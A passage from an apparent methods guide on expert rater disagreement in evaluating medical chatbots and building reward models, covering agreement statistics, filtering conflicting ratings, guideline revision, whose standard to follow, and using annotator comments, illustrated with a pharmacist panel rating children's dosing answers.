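Experts may agree more easily on doses. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated treatment recommendations from AI models and doctors, and the ICC of their averaged scores for dosage was 0.90. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies about 0.65 for one expert, so averaging three experts' scores would be enough to reach 0.8. Agreement on how patients should take the medicines was lower, at 0.75 for all five experts and 0.37 for one. A panel of pharmacists could therefore be reliable about the dose limit for a six-year-old but much less reliable about how the child should take the medicine.

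### Narrower questions and fuller cases

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk under other conditions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 overall for the psychiatrists.

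The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They also trained together, and the researchers checked for drift after every 30 conversations. This suggests that precise questions can remove much disagreement. But all six raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind the scoring guide, so they may have already shared its standards. Some conversations involved no risk, which also makes agreement easier. Clinicians can also agree that a chatbot followed a rule but disagree about whether the rule is right.

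Missing information is another cause of disagreement that developers can remove. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement was about whether a chatbot's answer met one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The table uses tags that physicians had assigned to some of the questions in a separate exercise.

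| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed more when the question left something out, but not when medicine had no clear answer. This is a reason for the pharmacists to include the child's age and weight in the test questions. Some questions should still omit them, because parents will too. For those, the panel could agree in advance that the best reply asks for the age.

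These tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the rest came from slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. Differences in strictness were not the main cause, since differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The psychiatrists' large offsets may therefore be partly due to the five-point scale, since physicians in HealthBench judged only whether an answer met a criterion.

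### Agreement gained by discarding

Developers can also raise agreement by deleting the ratings that disagree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of κ that counts large differences between ratings more heavily.

| Judgements included | κ |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three most similar for each pair, without the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart | 0.843 |
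| The same, without the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to a tie | 0.878 |

The raters' agreement did not improve between the first row and the last. Even if five people each picked a slight preference for one side of each pair at random, keeping three matching picks per pair would give a κ of 1. The final 0.878 measures how consistent the remaining labels are, and 0.489 is the better guide to how well the raters agreed.

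Some disagreement among raters is noise, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in preference data came from causes such as unclear tasks and differences in the style of the answers. This weakens the case for discarding conflicting ratings, which assumes that disagreement is mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues also report that standard Bradley–Terry reward models fail to account for such disagreements.

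A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns what people prefer when they agree. It still applies what it learned to contested answers, and the score doesn't show that people would disagree about them. In the pharmacists' data, the filter would keep most pairs about wrong limits and drop many about whether to state a dose or only refer the parent to a pharmacist. If the clearly good answers that remain usually state a dose, the reward model will favour stating one, although the panel never agreed on that.

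Discarding conflicting judgements to get cleaner labels may be reasonable for general helpfulness, and HelpSteer2-Preference produced strong reward models this way. It is riskier in medicine, where the discarded judgement may be the correct one. Developers who filter the training data should keep the contested pairs in the test data and report the results on them separately.

### Revising the guidelines

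*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026), a report on language models developed by Thomson Reuters, recommends working on the guidelines first. In earlier research cited in its appendix, 77% of the human evaluation guidelines examined had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case. A project leader and a language model check the draft guidelines for these flaws before any expert sees them.

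The experts then rate a trial batch chosen to include difficult cases. They work alone first, so that nobody follows the most confident colleague, then discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. After the main round, only the disputed cases go back to them. If two experts still can't agree, a neutral expert decides. Chen and colleagues advise against settling disputes by majority vote. The appendix presents this as a method that worked for the team but gives no agreement figures from before and after, so it is better evidence that the method is good practice than of how large its effect is.

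A similar procedure helped in the tutoring project described earlier, where He and colleagues' experts set unresolved cases aside until they had clearer guidance. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell when a new annotator joined who saw stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30% and 25%. The researchers discussed the disputed cases and revised the guidelines.

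Disagreement that remains after the guidelines are revised is more likely to be genuine, but this is hard to prove. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports a trial on about 50 samples, followed by a revision and a main round with five annotators for each sample. All five chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper presents as a sign that the guidelines were clear. However, this test would miss a rule with two possible readings, like the pharmacists' two readings of "complete", because such a rule would split the annotators into two groups, not five.

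### Whose standard to follow

The pharmacists disagree on whether the chatbot should state a child's dose, and rewording the guideline can't settle this until someone decides which rule it should contain. Suppose 12 pharmacists give a 5 to an answer with the correct dose and a 3 to a referral without a dose, while the other eight give the answer with the dose a 1 and the referral a 5. The table compares the main ways of handling this disagreement.

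| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the ratings | The referral wins, 3.8 to 3.4 |
| Take a majority vote | The dose wins, 12 to 8 |
| Discard the pair | The reward model gets no guidance on the question |
| Revise the guideline | Everyone applies one rule, once someone has chosen it |
| Learn one reward per pharmacist | Both standards survive, and someone chooses between them later |
| Ask someone with authority | The chatbot follows that decision, and the panel applies it |

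Averaging and voting pick different winners here, so Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice. Averaging can be reasonable because it accounts for how strongly the eight pharmacists object, but it assumes that a 1 from them means the same as a 1 from the other 12.

Developers can postpone choosing between the experts by learning a separate reward for each rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning, which models each annotator separately and lets developers choose whose judgements count and in what proportion. Each pharmacist would supply only 1,500 ratings under the plan, so the individual models would have to share most of what they learn. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they rate, so that developers know which standard each rating reflects. They also suggest that cases on which the experts disagree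 go to a person instead of being answered by the chatbot alone.

To decide who should choose, Coyne separates three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developers' own standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. If the two disagree, the developers can overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help establish a fact or report what a community thinks. For facts, developers should choose people with expertise, and agreement between them is a good sign. For a community's views, they need a representative sample, and the spread of opinion is part of the result.
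- **Authority.** Annotators decide on behalf of the people they represent. They need to be a random or representative group, and removing those who disagree would defeat the purpose.

Coyne uses the accuracy of a medication dose as an example of evidence about facts. The dose limit for a six-year-old is such a fact, so developers can look it up and overrule a pharmacist who is wrong. Whether to state doses to parents is also partly a factual question. If a trial found that parents who got only a referral gave more wrong doses, some of the eight might change their minds.

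The remaining question is which risk to accept, and reasonable people may never agree on the answer. For such questions, Coyne accepts extension or authority but not evidence. The hospital could set a policy, take responsibility for it and ask the panel to apply it, or a representative group that includes parents could decide. The 20 pharmacists don't have this authority because nobody chose them to represent the people who will use the chatbot.

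Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, with its own raters, instructions and checks, because one process would mix incompatible roles. The panel shouldn't combine the correctness of a dose and a view on whether the chatbot should have stated it into one score. Splitting the score leaves open how much each part should count, and Coyne acknowledges that the question of who decides applies to these weights too.

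### Using comments to find the cause

A 5 and a 2 look the same in the data whatever caused them, but the comments beside them can differ.

| Cause | Comment with the 5 | Comment with the 2 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | "correct limit" | "4 g is for adults, this child is six" | Show the first pharmacist the question again |
| Unclear guideline | "answers what she asked" | "no warning about cold remedies" | Define "complete" |
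| Missing context | "fine for a student" | "far too much for a small child" | Supply the age, or reward asking for it |
| Difference of principle | "states the dose clearly" | "should have sent her to a pharmacist" | Ask whoever sets the policy |

If reviewers settle a disagreement without recording their reasons, its cause may be lost for good. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026) describes 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety, on which two annotators disagreed 489 times. Two reviewers settled every disagreement, siding with the first annotator 164 times, with the second 245 times and with neither 80 times. They did not record why, so the researchers could later see which labels had changed but not what had caused the disagreements.

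A comment written at the time is still only a clue, because it may repeat the rating's mistake. *VariErr NLI* (2024) therefore adds a second round. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label in one sentence, then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. This helps to separate mistakes from labels that differ for good reasons. If the pharmacist withdraws her 5 when she sees the child's age, the rating was a mistake. If she and her colleague each find the other's reasoning sound but keep their own ratings, they probably differ in principle.

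Asking annotators to review answers may not remove much disagreement. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators reviewed their own or a colleague's answers, and on one task alpha, a measure of agreement, rose only from 0.685 to 0.731. Some of that rise may come from annotators following a colleague rather than correcting mistakes, so mistakes could account for even less of the original disagreement than the rise suggests.

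Matching ratings can also hide a disagreement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives an example in which a clinician and a language model both judged an answer incomplete. The clinician flagged the lack of a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of one about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Similarly, two pharmacists could both rate an answer 2, one because of the dose and the other because of the tone. A rewrite that fixed only the tone would leave the dose wrong. The developers should therefore also compare comments on a sample of answers where the ratings agree.
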